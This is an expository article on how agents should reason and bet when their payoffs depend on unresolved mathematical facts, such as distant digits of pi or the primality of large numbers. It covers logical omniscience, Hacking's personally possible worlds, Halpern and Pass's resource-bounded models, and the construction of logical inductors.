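# Agents whose utilities depend on unresolved mathematical facts

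## Background: why probability theory assumes that all mathematics is known

Decision theory is the study of how an agent (a person, a firm or a computer program) should choose when it does not know how its choices will turn out. In most textbook examples, the agent is uncertain about the physical world, such as tomorrow's weather or the fall of a coin. But an agent can also be uncertain about a mathematical fact that affects its payoff. Suppose a stranger offers to sell a woman a ticket that pays $10 if the millionth digit of pi is even and nothing if it is odd. A laptop could compute the digit in about a second, but she has no computing device or table of digits, and she must decide now how much she should pay for the ticket.

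Most people would say she should pay up to $5, because five of the ten digits are even and she knows nothing that favours one digit over another. This answer is sensible, but the standard theory of rational belief rules it out.

### Utility, credence and two sorts of ignorance

A utility is a number that measures how much an agent values an outcome. For sums this small, dollar amounts can serve as utilities. A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 (certain that a claim is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). The expected utility of an act is the average of its possible utilities, each weighted by the agent's credence that the act will produce it. If the agent's credence in "even" is one half, the ticket is worth ½ × $10 + ½ × $0 = $5.

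Suppes, in *The Measurement of Belief*, illustrates the theory with a distributor who must decide how many loaves to buy. He makes $21 on 700 loaves whatever the weather, $24 on 800 if the day is dry and $19 if it is wet, and $26.50 on 900 if it is dry and $17 if it is wet. If his credence in rain is one half, the expected returns on 700, 800 and 900 loaves are $21.00, $21.50 and $21.75, so he should buy 900. Once his credence in rain passes 0.6, he should buy 700. The statistician Leonard Savage generalised this by laying down axioms for an agent's preferences among acts. Anyone who satisfies the axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility, for some set of credences and some set of utilities.

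The arithmetic is the same if we replace "rain" with "the millionth digit is odd". The difficulty is whether the agent may have a credence of one half in such a claim at all.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) illustrates the difference between empirical and logical uncertainty with the example of a computer program. An observer who knows exactly what the program is may still be unsure of its output because she did not see the input, which perhaps depended on a coin toss. Or she may know both the program and the input but not have worked out the output; the program might compute whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even. How the coin landed is an empirical fact, which she can learn only by observing the world, whereas the output of a known program on a known input is a logical fact, which she can work out by reasoning or computation alone.

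Bayes' theorem provides a well-developed method for revising credences about empirical facts after new observations. Practical problems usually involve both empirical and mathematical ignorance. An engineer unsure whether a bridge will stand may have neither measured the steel nor solved the equations, and probability theory easily accommodates only the uncertainty from the missing measurements.

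### From one rule of probability to certainty about every theorem

The trouble comes from a seemingly harmless rule that if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. The rule holds because B is true in every case in which A is. For example, nobody should be more confident that it is raining hard than that it is raining. Garrabrant and colleagues apply the rule to a digit of pi, and it applies to the ticket as follows.

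1. Suppose that the millionth digit is in fact odd. A finite calculation proves it, so "the millionth digit is odd" is a theorem of arithmetic.
2. A theorem follows from any premise whatever, even one that has no bearing on it. So "1+1=2" implies "the millionth digit is odd".
3. By the rule, the agent's credence in "odd" must be at least as high as her credence in "1+1=2".
4. She is certain that 1+1=2. Her credence in "odd" must therefore be 1, and her credence in "even" must be 0.

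If the digit is even, the same steps lead to certainty that it is even. The ticket is therefore worth either exactly $10 or nothing, and valuing it at $5 is an error. Becoming certain of an answer chosen at random would not help, because she has to be certain of the correct one.

The same result follows from how the theory represents uncertainty. The distributor divides his credence between two possible states, rain and no rain. The ticket involves only one possible state, because pi could not have had a different millionth digit, so the agent must assign all its credence to that state.

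Philosophers call this assumption logical omniscience, meaning that the agent is certain of every logical truth. "Logical" is used broadly here to include truths of arithmetic, such as the value of a digit of pi, as well as truths of pure logic. In *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, Smithies (2015) observes that it would be strange to require certainty about pure logic but excuse ignorance of arithmetic, and he thinks the reasons for requiring certainty apply to both.

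For a long time the assumption did little harm. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, points to the problems on which Bayesians first tried out their methods, such as judging from twenty tosses whether a coin is fair. These problems have few hypotheses, the possible evidence is easy to list, and anyone who understands the problem can see which claims follow from which, so it is safe to assume that the agent can too.

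The best-known argument for the assumption, due to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, is about bets. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in rain and also 0.6 in no rain. Given those credences, she should be willing to pay $5.90 for a ticket worth $10 if it rains, and $5.90 for one worth $10 if it does not. The two tickets cost her $11.80 and exactly one pays out, so she loses $1.80 whatever the weather. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. The conclusion is that credences are irrational if they leave someone open to a Dutch book. A later argument by James Joyce uses accuracy instead of money. If credences break the rules of probability, some other credences are closer to the truth in every possible world.

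Both arguments imply that the woman with the ticket is irrational. Suppose again that the digit is odd. At a credence of one half she will pay $4.90 for a ticket on "even", and she loses the $4.90 in every possible world, because no possible world contains an even millionth digit. This is technically a sure loss, but the bookmaker who exploited the confused weather-watcher needed to know only her credences, whereas a bookmaker must know the digit to choose which ticket to sell to the woman. He is better informed than she is, like a bookmaker who has already seen the coin, and losing money to a better-informed person is not usually a sign of irrationality.

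### Good, Savage and Hacking

The statistician I. J. Good had noticed the difficulty by 1950, and Garrabrant and colleagues know of no one who recognized it earlier. They also credit him with a first attempt at a remedy, a weaker form of coherence (obeying the rules of probability) that a reasoner with limited powers could satisfy. They trace to him the requirement that a machine be able to carry out any method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims.

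In a talk that he published as *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), Savage criticized his own theory with the example of a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the theory, she would have to compute the digit, even if the computing cost more than the prize. That cost is a separate problem, because a theory that assumes all computing is already done cannot account for it. Garrabrant and colleagues also find in Savage's paper an early form of the idea behind the $5 price, which is that when an agent has no knowledge that bears on a mathematical claim, her credence should match the rate at which similar claims turn out true.

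The philosopher Ian Hacking replied the same year in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, which opens with the example of the remote digit. He proposed that coherence should require an agent to respect only the implications she has recognised. If A implies B, she may be more confident of A than of B only until she recognises the implication.

Pettigrew's restatement shows where Hacking's proposal enters the betting argument. A sure loss is a loss in every world on some list, so the argument needs a rule for which worlds to include. The traditional argument includes all and only the logically possible worlds. Hacking's list contains every world that the agent has not yet ruled out by observation, proof or any other thinking. Pettigrew calls these the personally possible worlds. Some of them are logically impossible. For example, a beginner in number theory may not have ruled out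 a world with only finitely many primes. Learning mathematics therefore rules out worlds, just as learning about the weather does.

Pettigrew works through an example with three sentences, A, B and C. C is the sentence "A or B", but the agent has not yet attended to its form. She starts with eight combinations of true and false to consider, and as she rules some out, her credences must meet stricter conditions.

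| What the agent has worked out | Combinations left | What coherence requires of her |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how A, B and C are related | 8 | Any credences from 0 to 1 will do |
| C is "A or B" | 4 | Her credence in C is no lower than in A or in B, and no higher than the two added together |
| A and B cannot both be true | 3 | Her credence in C equals the two added together |

By the last row she obeys the ordinary laws of probability for these three sentences, and she got there by reasoning, without starting out omniscient.

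The philosopher Sinan Dogramaci objects that this approach may never oblige anyone to be certain of anything, because any proposition might be one that somebody has failed to rule out. Pettigrew answers that the obligation still exists but varies from person to person. He has taught logic for years and has proved certain formulas many times, so he must be certain of them, though a first-year student need not be. This answer seems right, though limited.

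A more serious limitation is that the proposal does not settle the price of the ticket. The agent's list still includes both the world where the digit is even and the world where it is odd, so Hacking's rule permits a credence of one half, which the old rule forbade. But it also permits a credence of 0.99 in "even", and a price of $9.90, from someone with no reason to favour even digits. Garrabrant and colleagues note more generally that relaxing the rule until somebody proves the implication leaves open what the probabilities should be in the meantime. Their answer, the logical inductor, is a process that prices mathematical sentences so that no efficient trader can make unlimited profit from the prices.

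### Omniscience as an ideal

Some philosophers defend the rule that a rational agent must be certain of every logical truth. They agree that nobody meets this standard, but nobody is perfectly just either, and that does not make justice the wrong standard. Richard Foley challenged this defense in 1993. If knowing all of logic is an ideal that people approach more or less closely, so is knowing all the empirical facts, yet no one calls a person irrational for not knowing how a hidden coin landed. Defenders of the rule therefore need to explain why not knowing a distant digit of pi is different.

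David Christensen's reply, which Smithies develops, compares two hikers. Kelly knows two things, that there is a grizzly bear cub close by and that being close to one is dangerous, but she fails to put them together and keeps walking. Cherry also knows that people near grizzly cubs are in danger, but she does not know that Kelly is near one, so she does not worry about her. Neither concludes that Kelly is in danger, but only Kelly has reasoned badly. On this view, logical omniscience is the limit of good reasoning, because an agent who made no mistakes of Kelly's sort would know all of logic. Empirical omniscience is different, because an agent could avoid all such mistakes and still not know where the bears are.

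The argument is good, and it explains why a mathematical slip can look like a failure of reason when a gap in one's information does not. Two objections to it are weaker than they first appear. The first is that people cannot be obliged to do the impossible. Smithies answers that a belief can be irrational even if the person cannot give it up. For example, a patient may be unable to give up the delusion that his wife is an impostor, but the belief is still irrational. The second objection is that the standard is too high. Smithies replies by distinguishing ideal rationality from everyday rationality, which allows for human limits and excuses a good deal of ignorance. de Canson (2020), in *Beliefs About the Unobserved*, answers this second objection differently. She holds that it gets its force from judging beliefs by their consequences, and that if a rational belief is one that the agent's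 means of inquiry warrant, the objection is hard even to state.

Not everyone accepts logical omniscience even as an ideal. Skipper, in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic*, argues that it can conflict with the requirement to proportion belief to evidence. A flawless reasoner might prove a theorem and then receive strong but misleading evidence that somebody has drugged her and that her proofs are nonsense. Remaining certain looks dogmatic. Smithies holds that she keeps her full justification for the theorem and that the evidence can only stop her from using it. They disagree about whether misleading evidence can make it rational to doubt a proof.

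These arguments don't tell the woman with the ticket how to bet. Even if an ideal reasoner would know the digit, she doesn't, so she can't follow the advice to "be certain of the right answer". Imitating the ideal in part is also risky. An ideal reasoner's credence would be 0 or 1, so suppose she guesses "even", adopts a credence of 1, and pays $9 for the ticket. If she did this for many distant digits, roughly half of them would be even, and she would collect about $5 for each $9 she spent. A credence of one half breaks the rules of probability, but at a price of $5 it loses her nothing on average. A theory for bounded agents (those with limited time, memory and computing power) has to compare imperfect agents in this way, which an account of the ideal reasoner does not do. Smithies need not disagree, since his account describes perfect rationality and isn't meant as practical guidance.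 Pettigrew likewise keeps omniscience as a requirement for agents without limits on computing or storage, and drops it for everyone else.

### How mathematics can enter a payoff

An agent's utility can depend on mathematics in three ways, and the ticket on pi is an example of the simplest. A logical fact determines the payoff, and the situation is otherwise ordinary. The same is true of a bet on whether some enormous number is prime, or of a long series of choices whose payoffs all take too long to compute. In these cases the agent lacks a sensible credence and a way to decide how much effort to spend on improving it. With both, it could calculate expected utilities in the usual way.

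A good credence is not enough to settle what to do if the payoff depends on what the agent would have done had the mathematics come out the other way. Many thought experiments in this area involve Omega, an honest and reliable predictor. Suppose Omega computes the digit, announces that it is odd and asks for $100. Omega adds that if the digit had been even, it would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if it had predicted that she would pay the $100 in the odd case. Now that she knows the digit is odd, she gains nothing by paying. Yet at her earlier credence of one half, a policy of paying was worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100, or $4,950, and updateless decision theory is the rule of following whichever policy looked best beforehand. She can therefore know the digit and still not know whether to pay. The offer also refers to what would have happened if pi had been different, and it is far from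 clear what that means.

An agent can also value mathematics itself. Someone might care what certain mathematical structures contain, much as other people care about strangers they will never meet. An engineer might define a machine's goal as whatever a particular program would output, even though the program would take longer than the age of the universe to run. Unlike the woman with the ticket, who knows what $10 is worth to her but not whether she will get it, the machine may know exactly what each of its actions would bring about but have no idea which result is better.

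## A bet on a large number when computing costs something

The woman with the ticket could not compute the digit. Most bounded agents can compute a little, but it takes time or effort, so they have to decide how much of it to do. Halpern and Pass (2011) study this decision with a simple bet in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*. Someone shows an agent a whole number and asks whether it is prime. The agent wins $1,000 for a right answer, loses $1,000 for a wrong one, and gets $1 for saying "pass".

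If the agent's credence in its answer is p, answering is worth p × $1,000 − (1 − p) × $1,000, or $2,000p − $1,000. This is more than $1 when p is above 0.5005. Halpern and Pass expect many people to pass on all but the simplest numbers, and they may well be right, since people dislike the prospect of losing $1,000. But an agent that cares only about expected dollars should pass only when its credence is almost exactly one half, which is not the case for most large numbers.

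### What a certain answer is worth

According to the prime number theorem, the share of primes among the whole numbers near N is about 1 divided by the natural logarithm of N. MacFie (2017) mentions the theorem in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* as one way to arrive at a credence that a given number is prime. For numbers near 10^100 the logarithm is about 230, so about 1 in 230 is prime.

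Suppose a lottery machine drew the number at random from that range. Saying "composite" without any calculation is then worth $1,000 − $2,000/230, or about $991.30. An agent that knew the answer for certain would collect $1,000. Certainty is therefore worth only about $8.70 more than the guess, and an agent that would have to spend $10 worth of effort on a full test should not run it. (Computers can test numbers of this size quickly. Halpern and Pass ask the reader to suppose that the agent doesn't have one.)

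Looking at a large number's last digit costs almost nothing. If the digit is 0, 2, 4, 5, 6 or 8, the number is composite. If it is 1, 3, 7 or 9, the chance that the number is prime rises to about 1 in 92, so "composite" is still by far the better guess. Looking never changes the guess, but if the full test costs $10, looking first is worth about $4.70 because the agent can then run the test only when it is worth the price. Without looking, the agent skips the test and expects $991.30. After looking, it collects a certain $1,000 on six-tenths of the numbers and tests the rest, which brings in $990 rather than the roughly $978 expected from guessing. The average is 0.6 × $1,000 + 0.4 × $990 = $996.

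This assumes that the number was chosen at random. An opponent who wants the agent to lose can look for a prime and offer that, and then an agent that always says "composite" loses $1,000. The agent can't infer how often this opponent offers primes from how common they are near 10^100. If the opponent offers primes half the time and the agent can't tell which numbers are prime, any answer is worth $0 on average. The agent should then pass, and knowing the answer for certain is now worth $999 more than passing.

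Halpern and Pass find the same contrast with numbers below 2^40 (about a trillion). For random numbers, always answering "not prime" does nearly as well as a perfect method. If primes and composites are equally likely, a perfect method is worth almost ten times as much as passing. MacFie considers the extreme case, judging a way of assigning credences by how it does on the worst possible inputs. The best policy is then to assign one half to everything, unless the agent can solve the problem exactly. So the $991 depends on how somebody selected the number, which is an empirical fact, and an agent that doesn't know this needs a credence about it as well.

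### Choosing a program instead of an answer

In Halpern and Pass's formal model, the agent chooses a program, and the program gives the answer. They represent programs as Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer running a fixed set of instructions. Here a program reads the number and outputs "prime", "not prime" or "pass". It also has a complexity on each input, which can stand for its running time, the memory it uses, its size, or how hard it was to think of. The agent's utility depends on both the payoff and the complexity. The expected utility of a program M is

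EU(M) = Σ Pr(s, t) × u(s, t, O(M, s, t), C(M, s, t)),

where the sum runs over every state of the world s and every input t. Pr(s, t) is the agent's credence in that combination, O is the output of M, C is its complexity, and u is the resulting utility. The agent should choose the program with the highest total.

In the worked example from *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018), a right answer is worth 10, passing is worth 1, and 10 is deducted if the program takes more than 2^20 steps (about a million). Suppose the agent is sure that a certain program always answers correctly, but has a credence of only 2/3 that it will finish in time. A late right answer is worth 0, so the program is worth ⅔ × 10 + ⅓ × 0, or about 6.7, much better than passing at once. A fast program that is usually right and passes when it gets stuck might be better still. Halpern,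 Pass and Seeman use the model to justify such quick and dirty methods.

The states in this model have to include some in which mathematics is false. If arithmetic held in every state, 91 would be composite in all of them, because it is 7 × 13. The best program for an agent that has already seen the number would then print "not prime" immediately, whatever the input, because that answer is correct and requires no computation. This program would be best even for an agent that has no idea whether 91 is prime. Halpern and colleagues point out that, for every number, some trivial program of this kind would be optimal.

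One possible solution is to make the agent choose its program before it sees the number, since no program that always prints the same answer is right about every input. MacFie similarly holds that uncertainty about mathematics only makes sense for a whole set of questions, because the best response to any single question is the truth. But this doesn't help an agent that has already seen the number. A second problem remains, because the running time of a program on a given input is also a mathematical fact, which a logically omniscient agent would already know.

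Halpern and Pass therefore allow states in which 91 is prime, or in which a program that needs a million steps stops after a thousand. Philosophers call these impossible possible worlds, and they are closely related to Hacking's personally possible worlds. Like Hacking's proposal, the model does not specify how much credence each impossible world should get.

Once the agent has its credences, we can use the model to calculate what computing is worth. Decision theorists already measured the value of a piece of information as the expected utility of the best act after learning it, averaged over everything one might learn, minus the expected utility of the best act now. Halpern and Pass use the same definition with programs in place of acts. The $8.70 above is a value of this kind.

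The definition also covers information that helps only with computing. Suppose a safe holds a secret worth $1,000,000 and opens with a combination of 40 binary digits. The first 20 digits reveal nothing about the secret, so their value is zero under the ordinary calculation. But an agent with time for 2^20 attempts has about one chance in a million of opening the safe without those digits and is certain to open it with them. Learning them raises its expected gain from about 95 cents to $1,000,000.

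### Deciding whether to compute

Working out whether a computation is worth running is itself a computation, as Halpern and Pass acknowledge. For example, their agent needs a credence that a given program will halt within 10,000 steps. They assume that it has one, though finding a good one could take a lot of work. The agent might first consider how much work to put into that estimate, but that would take work too, and so on. Savage suspected that a theory that accounted for the effort of thinking would run into paradox, though he could not prove it.

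Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, illustrates the regress with a choice between $100 for certain and a gamble that pays $0 if a given 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. The agent can take the $100, take the gamble, or try to find out whether the number is prime. Each new way to reduce its uncertainty adds another uncertainty, because the agent may not know whether its calculator can handle 500 digits, or whether a book of algorithms it could buy is any good.

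Lipman's solution is to build the complete list of options. He starts with the basic acts and adds every way the agent could resolve its uncertainty about them, then every way to resolve its uncertainty about those additions, and so on. He proves that this process eventually reaches a list to which the next step adds nothing, although it may have to continue beyond every finite stage. The agent then takes the option on the final list that looks best to it. It doesn't go through the stages itself, which are only the economist's way of describing its situation. The proof shows that economists can consistently model a bounded agent as choosing the best way to decide, but it doesn't show how the agent could find the best option on such a long list.

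In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, Thorstad (2022) doubts that anyone faces a problem like Lipman's, because each further level of deliberation takes much more effort than the last and soon brings very little benefit. Other theorists look for a level beyond which more deliberation always leads to the same act, and conclude that this act is the rational one. Thorstad mainly objects that both approaches count an act as rational whenever it results from rational deliberation. In a well-known puzzle he discusses, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, when it costs five. They may be sensible to trust quick answers in general, because checking everything would take too long, but their reasoning about the ball was still bad.

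*On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014) starts by observing that people stop deliberating at some finite point, and asks what makes it rational to stop. For the random 100-digit number, the answer is that an agent that says "composite" straight away gives up at most $8.70 on average. By the agent's own credences, that is the value of certainty, and no amount of computing, or of thinking about whether to compute, can be worth more. This argument only works because the agent had a credence of 1 in 230 that the number was prime before it began to deliberate. Against the opponent who offers primes half the time, the limit is $999, which gives the agent little reason to stop. MacFie avoids the regress by assuming that the theorist can always do whatever analysis is needed. That is reasonable for comparing methods from the outside, but the agent can't make the same assumption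 about itself.

Even if the agent decides to compute the best choice, the computation may not be feasible. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, considers an agent that receives a signal about a hidden state. The agent knows exactly which random process produced the signal, but has no table of how likely each signal is in each state. Unless a single act is best in every state, no efficient algorithm can always find the best act, assuming that P differs from PP, as is standard in complexity theory. This is true even if only two signals are possible. Under the related assumption that P differs from NP, no efficient deterministic algorithm can guarantee, after every signal, even a slightly better result than it could get by ignoring the signals. If the number of possible signals is limited, the agent can do nearly as well as possible most of the time by running the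 process many times and counting the results. Liu's theorems are about the hardest cases, so they are compatible with some bets being easy, such as the one on a random 100-digit number.

### Measuring how incoherent the agent is

All these models are meant to allow a credence of one half in a mathematical claim. In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) instead concede that such a credence is incoherent, and ask how incoherent it is. They complain that proposals like Hacking's include no decision theory, so an agent has no guidance on how to use its relaxed credences. Halpern and Pass's model partly answers that complaint, because it specifies how the agent should choose.

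Their measure starts from the Dutch book. It divides the profit a gambler could guarantee himself from the agent's prices by the size of the bets. For a single mathematical quantity, one version of the measure is the distance between the agent's price and the true value. If the woman prices a $1 ticket on "even" at 50 cents, her incoherence is 0.5 whether the digit is even or odd.

Seidenfeld and colleagues apply this to someone who knows that pi begins 3.14159 but not the next digit. Suppose she picks points at random inside a circle and counts how many fall in a square whose corners lie on the circle. The share that do approaches 2/π, or about 0.6366. She starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which is incoherent because the share is a mathematical constant. After each point, she updates her credences by Bayes' theorem, as if the share were an ordinary unknown quantity.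 They find that her credences almost surely converge to the true value and that her measured incoherence shrinks to zero. An agent can therefore learn mathematics by Bayesian methods even if she starts with incoherent credences. In their example, 10^16 points are enough for a credence above 0.999 that the next digit is 2.

That is an absurd amount of work for one early digit of pi, and the measure gives her no rule for when to stop. It also gives no reason to begin at one half. If the digit is as likely to be even as odd, a price of 99 cents has an incoherence of 0.01 half the time and 0.99 the other half, which averages 0.5, the same as for a price of 50 cents. Squaring the distances would favour 50 cents, with an average of 0.25 against about 0.49. MacFie recommends penalties of this sort, which reward an agent for stating its actual credence.

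### Reading the agent's states from its bets

Halpern and Pass leave it to the theorist to decide which false states to include. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2020), in *Failures of Contingent Thinking*, infer them from the agent's bets. Suppose a woman holds a ticket that pays if a certain number is divisible by 3, and someone offers to make it also pay if the number's digits add up to a multiple of 3. She will pay nothing for this change if she knows that the two conditions are equivalent. If she would pay something, she must think that the second condition could hold without the first.

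They say that an agent perceives that A implies B if adding A as a further way to win never raises the value of a bet that already wins on B. They prove that if her preferences among bets satisfy two weak conditions, the main one being that they are transitive, there is a set of states that matches all the implications she perceives, though some of these states may be logically impossible. Under a few stronger conditions, she values each bet at its prize multiplied by the likelihood she gives to the states in which she thinks it wins, so she maximises expected utility over these states.

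Piermont and Zuazo-Garin illustrate this with a voting experiment by Ignacio Esponda and Emanuel Vespa. The true colour was equally likely to be red or blue, and each subject saw a hint that was right two-thirds of the time. The subject and two computers then voted, and the subject won $20 if the majority chose the true colour. If the colour was red, the computers always voted red. If it was blue, each voted blue with probability 2/3. A subject's vote could matter only if the computers disagreed, and they could disagree only if the colour was blue, so it was best to vote blue whatever the hint. Even after 40 rounds, 80% of subjects failed to do this. Subjects who saw the computers' votes first did much better. In Piermont and Zuazo-Garin's model, the subjects' states include some in which the colour is red and their vote still decides the result. A subject who sees the computers disagree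 can rule out those states without working out why they are impossible.

An earlier model in Lipman's *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (1999) also builds impossible states out of preferences. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin object that the model requires the economist to know what the agent would prefer after every possible piece of information, which nobody could observe. The model also describes the options in terms of the true states, which in effect reveals to the agent which states are real.

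The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects more broadly that many writers on logical omniscience model only the surface of the problem. A chess player may know the rules and the position of every piece and still not see that her opponent can checkmate her. Schwarz argues that explaining this oversight requires a model of how she stores and retrieves information. His objection applies to Piermont and Zuazo-Garin's states, which represent that she missed the checkmate but not why. Their method also takes an agent's credences as given, so, like Hacking's rule, it permits a price of $9.90 for the ticket on pi.

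## How logical induction prices the digits of pi

Paying $9.90 for the ticket on pi looks foolish because anyone who kept paying such prices for digit after digit would lose more and more money. Logical induction turns this idea into an exact test of an agent's credences.

### Prices, traders and exploitation

The agent uses a program that slowly proves theorems. By day n, the program has listed a finite set of sentences, Dₙ, which includes every sentence listed on earlier days. Garrabrant and colleagues call this growing list a deductive process. In their standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. A "day" is a step in the calculation, and the agent may compute for longer on each day than on the day before.

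A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the agent posts a price from $0 to $1 for a share in every sentence, and it must buy or sell shares at that price. A price of 10 cents for "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7" means the agent's credence in that sentence is 0.1. A market is the whole sequence of daily price lists, and a program must be able to compute it.

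A trader is a program that writes a trading strategy for each day. One simple strategy buys whichever is cheaper of A and "not not A" and sells the other, in proportion to the difference in price. It makes money without any information about A. A strategy may use all prices through the current day, but its orders must vary continuously with them, so that a tiny change in a price never makes an order jump. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to write its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

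Many of a trader's shares will be in sentences that the deductive process has not settled. To value these, Garrabrant and colleagues use worlds that may be mathematically impossible, as Hacking did. A world is any assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it makes every sentence in Dₙ true and treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly. A trader's net worth in a world is its cash plus the value its shares have there, and a share it has sold counts as a debt.

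A trader exploits the market if its net worth, over all days and all the worlds plausible on those days, never falls below some fixed figure but has no upper limit. Suppose the agent prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 10, the trader's largest possible loss is $4.50, on day 9, in a world where the sentence is false. From day 10 the sentence is true in every plausible world, so the trader gains 50 cents on each share. Its total gain is $5 by day 10 and $500 by day 1,000, and it keeps growing without limit.

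A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose arithmetic proves "A or B" but neither A nor B. A trader that buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents spends $5. Once "A or B" appears on the list, the trader's 20 shares are together worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

A market satisfies the logical induction criterion relative to a deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market relative to that process. Such a market is called a logical inductor.

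The logical induction criterion is the old Dutch book test with a weaker opponent and a stricter standard for exploitation. A bookmaker who knows the digit can make a certain profit from the woman, but this does not count against her because it is a single finite sum. To exploit her, he would have to keep finding tickets that guarantee him a profit forever, using only a limited amount of computing each day.

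### Building the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every deductive process, some program meets this standard, and they show how to build one. It is not obvious that such a program exists, because there are infinitely many traders and they all see the prices before they trade.

The construction starts from a list of all the efficient traders. No general method can determine whether a program is efficient, so the list pairs every possible program with every possible time limit. If a program does not produce a valid strategy for a given day within its time limit, it makes no trade that day. The list therefore includes every efficient trader and no inefficient ones. The kth trader starts on day k, so only finitely many are active at once.

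Next, each trader gets a budget. Without one, a reckless trader's losses could hide a clever trader's gains when the construction adds their trades together. With a budget of b dollars, the construction shrinks each trade so that the trader's net loss cannot exceed b dollars in any plausible world. If its possible losses reach b, the trader stops trading for good. A budget has no effect on a trader that never risks that much.

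Nobody can say in advance how large a budget a given trader needs. The construction therefore combines copies of every trader, one for each whole-number budget, into one trading firm. It multiplies the trades of the kth trader with budget b by 2^(−k−b), so the third trader with a $5 budget trades at 1/256 of its normal size. With these weights the firm can never be more than $2 down. If some efficient trader could exploit the market, one of its copies would have a budget large enough never to restrict its trades. The firm would receive a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited gains, so its own gains would be unlimited too. So if the firm cannot exploit the market, no efficient trader can.

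The last step is to find prices that defeat the firm, but the firm's orders depend on the day's prices, which the agent has yet to set. The agent can adjust any provisional list of prices by raising the price of each sentence by the number of shares the firm would buy at those prices, or lowering it by the number the firm would sell, while keeping every price between $0 and $1. This adjustment is continuous because the traders' strategies are, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem implies that it leaves at least one list unchanged.

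Suppose the firm trades shares in only one sentence and orders 6 − 10p shares at a price of p dollars. At 50 cents it buys one share, and the adjustment raises the price to $1. At 70 cents it sells one share, and the price drops to $0. At 60 cents it orders nothing, so the price doesn't change.

When no price moves, the firm is buying only sentences that cost $1 and selling only sentences that cost nothing. Neither sort of trade can make money, whatever the truth is. The exact fixed point may contain prices that are not fractions, so the agent searches through lists of fractions until it finds one at which the firm can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n. These gains add up to at most $1 in total. The firm therefore does not exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader.

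The continuity requirement is essential because a sentence can refer to its own price. For example, a sentence can be true if and only if its price on day n is below 50 cents. If a trader could buy this sentence at every price below 50 cents and sell it at every other price, it would trade at every price. A continuous trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must order nothing at some price in between. For a series of such sentences, one for each day, a logical inductor's prices converge to 50 cents.

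### A price that stays at 15 cents

In the pi example from Garrabrant and colleagues, sentence n is "digit number Ack(n, n) of pi is a 7", where Ack is the Ackermann function. Ack grows so quickly that Ack(4, 4) already has more digits than anyone could write down, so the sentences are quick to write but take the deductive process an immense time to settle. The example uses such distant digits because an efficient trader has time to compute the nth digit of pi by day n. The price of "the nth digit of pi is a 7" on day n must therefore approach $1 if the digit is a 7 and $0 if it isn't, as n grows.

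Suppose that about a tenth of these sentences are true, but the agent prices sentence n at 15 cents on each day n. A trader can profit by selling one share of each sentence. On 1,000 shares it takes in $150. About 100 of the sentences prove true, so it pays out about $100 and keeps about $50, or 5 cents a share.

To exploit the market, the trader must also keep its losses limited in every plausible world. In one such world, all the unsettled sentences it has bet against are true, and it loses 85 cents on each share. If it sold a share every day, it would sell shares far faster than proofs arrived, and its possible loss would grow without limit. So the trader sells one share at a time and waits for the proof before selling another. It may have an unlucky run of 7s at the start, but it loses only a finite amount. After that, settled shares earn it 5 cents each on average, and the unsettled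 share can never lose it more than $1. Its net worth can therefore grow without limit but never fall below a fixed level, so it exploits the market.

The trader must also satisfy the rules on continuity and speed. It sells nothing at 12.5 cents or less, its full allowance at 15 cents or more, and a proportionate amount in between. Checking whether a sentence has been proved could take too long, so on day n the trader limits the number of steps for each check and treats the sentence as unsettled if the check does not finish. The published proof covers the opposite case, in which the price is too low and the trader buys.

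The same argument works for margins smaller than 5 cents. If the price of sentence n on day n were above 10.1 cents on infinitely many days, a trader with narrower thresholds would also make unlimited money, only more slowly. If the price kept falling below 9.9 cents, a trader could make unlimited money by buying. So in a logical inductor, the price of sentence n on day n must approach 10 cents. Much later, when the deductive process settles the sentence, its price moves to $1 or $0.

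### The assumption about pi

The argument assumed that a tenth of the sentences the trader sold were true. But the trader sells only on certain days, and 7s might be more common on those days even if a tenth of the sentences in the whole series are true. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require the series to be pseudorandom.

Their definition uses rules that give each sentence i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, where the weights add up to infinity. A rule must be efficient, but it may use the market's prices, so long as the weights vary continuously with them. Let tᵢ be 1 if sentence i is provable and 0 if it is not. The series is pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every such rule,

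(w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + wₙtₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) approaches p as n grows.

If the weights are all 0 or 1, a rule picks out some of the sentences. The assumption is then that no efficient rule can pick out infinitely many of these digits among which the frequency of 7s differs from one in ten.

Garrabrant and colleagues assume this about pi without proving it. If it were false, 10 cents could be the wrong price. For example, if a fifth of the even-numbered sentences were true and none of the odd-numbered ones were, the overall frequency would still be a tenth, but a trader could buy on even days and sell on odd days until the prices alternated between 20 cents and zero.

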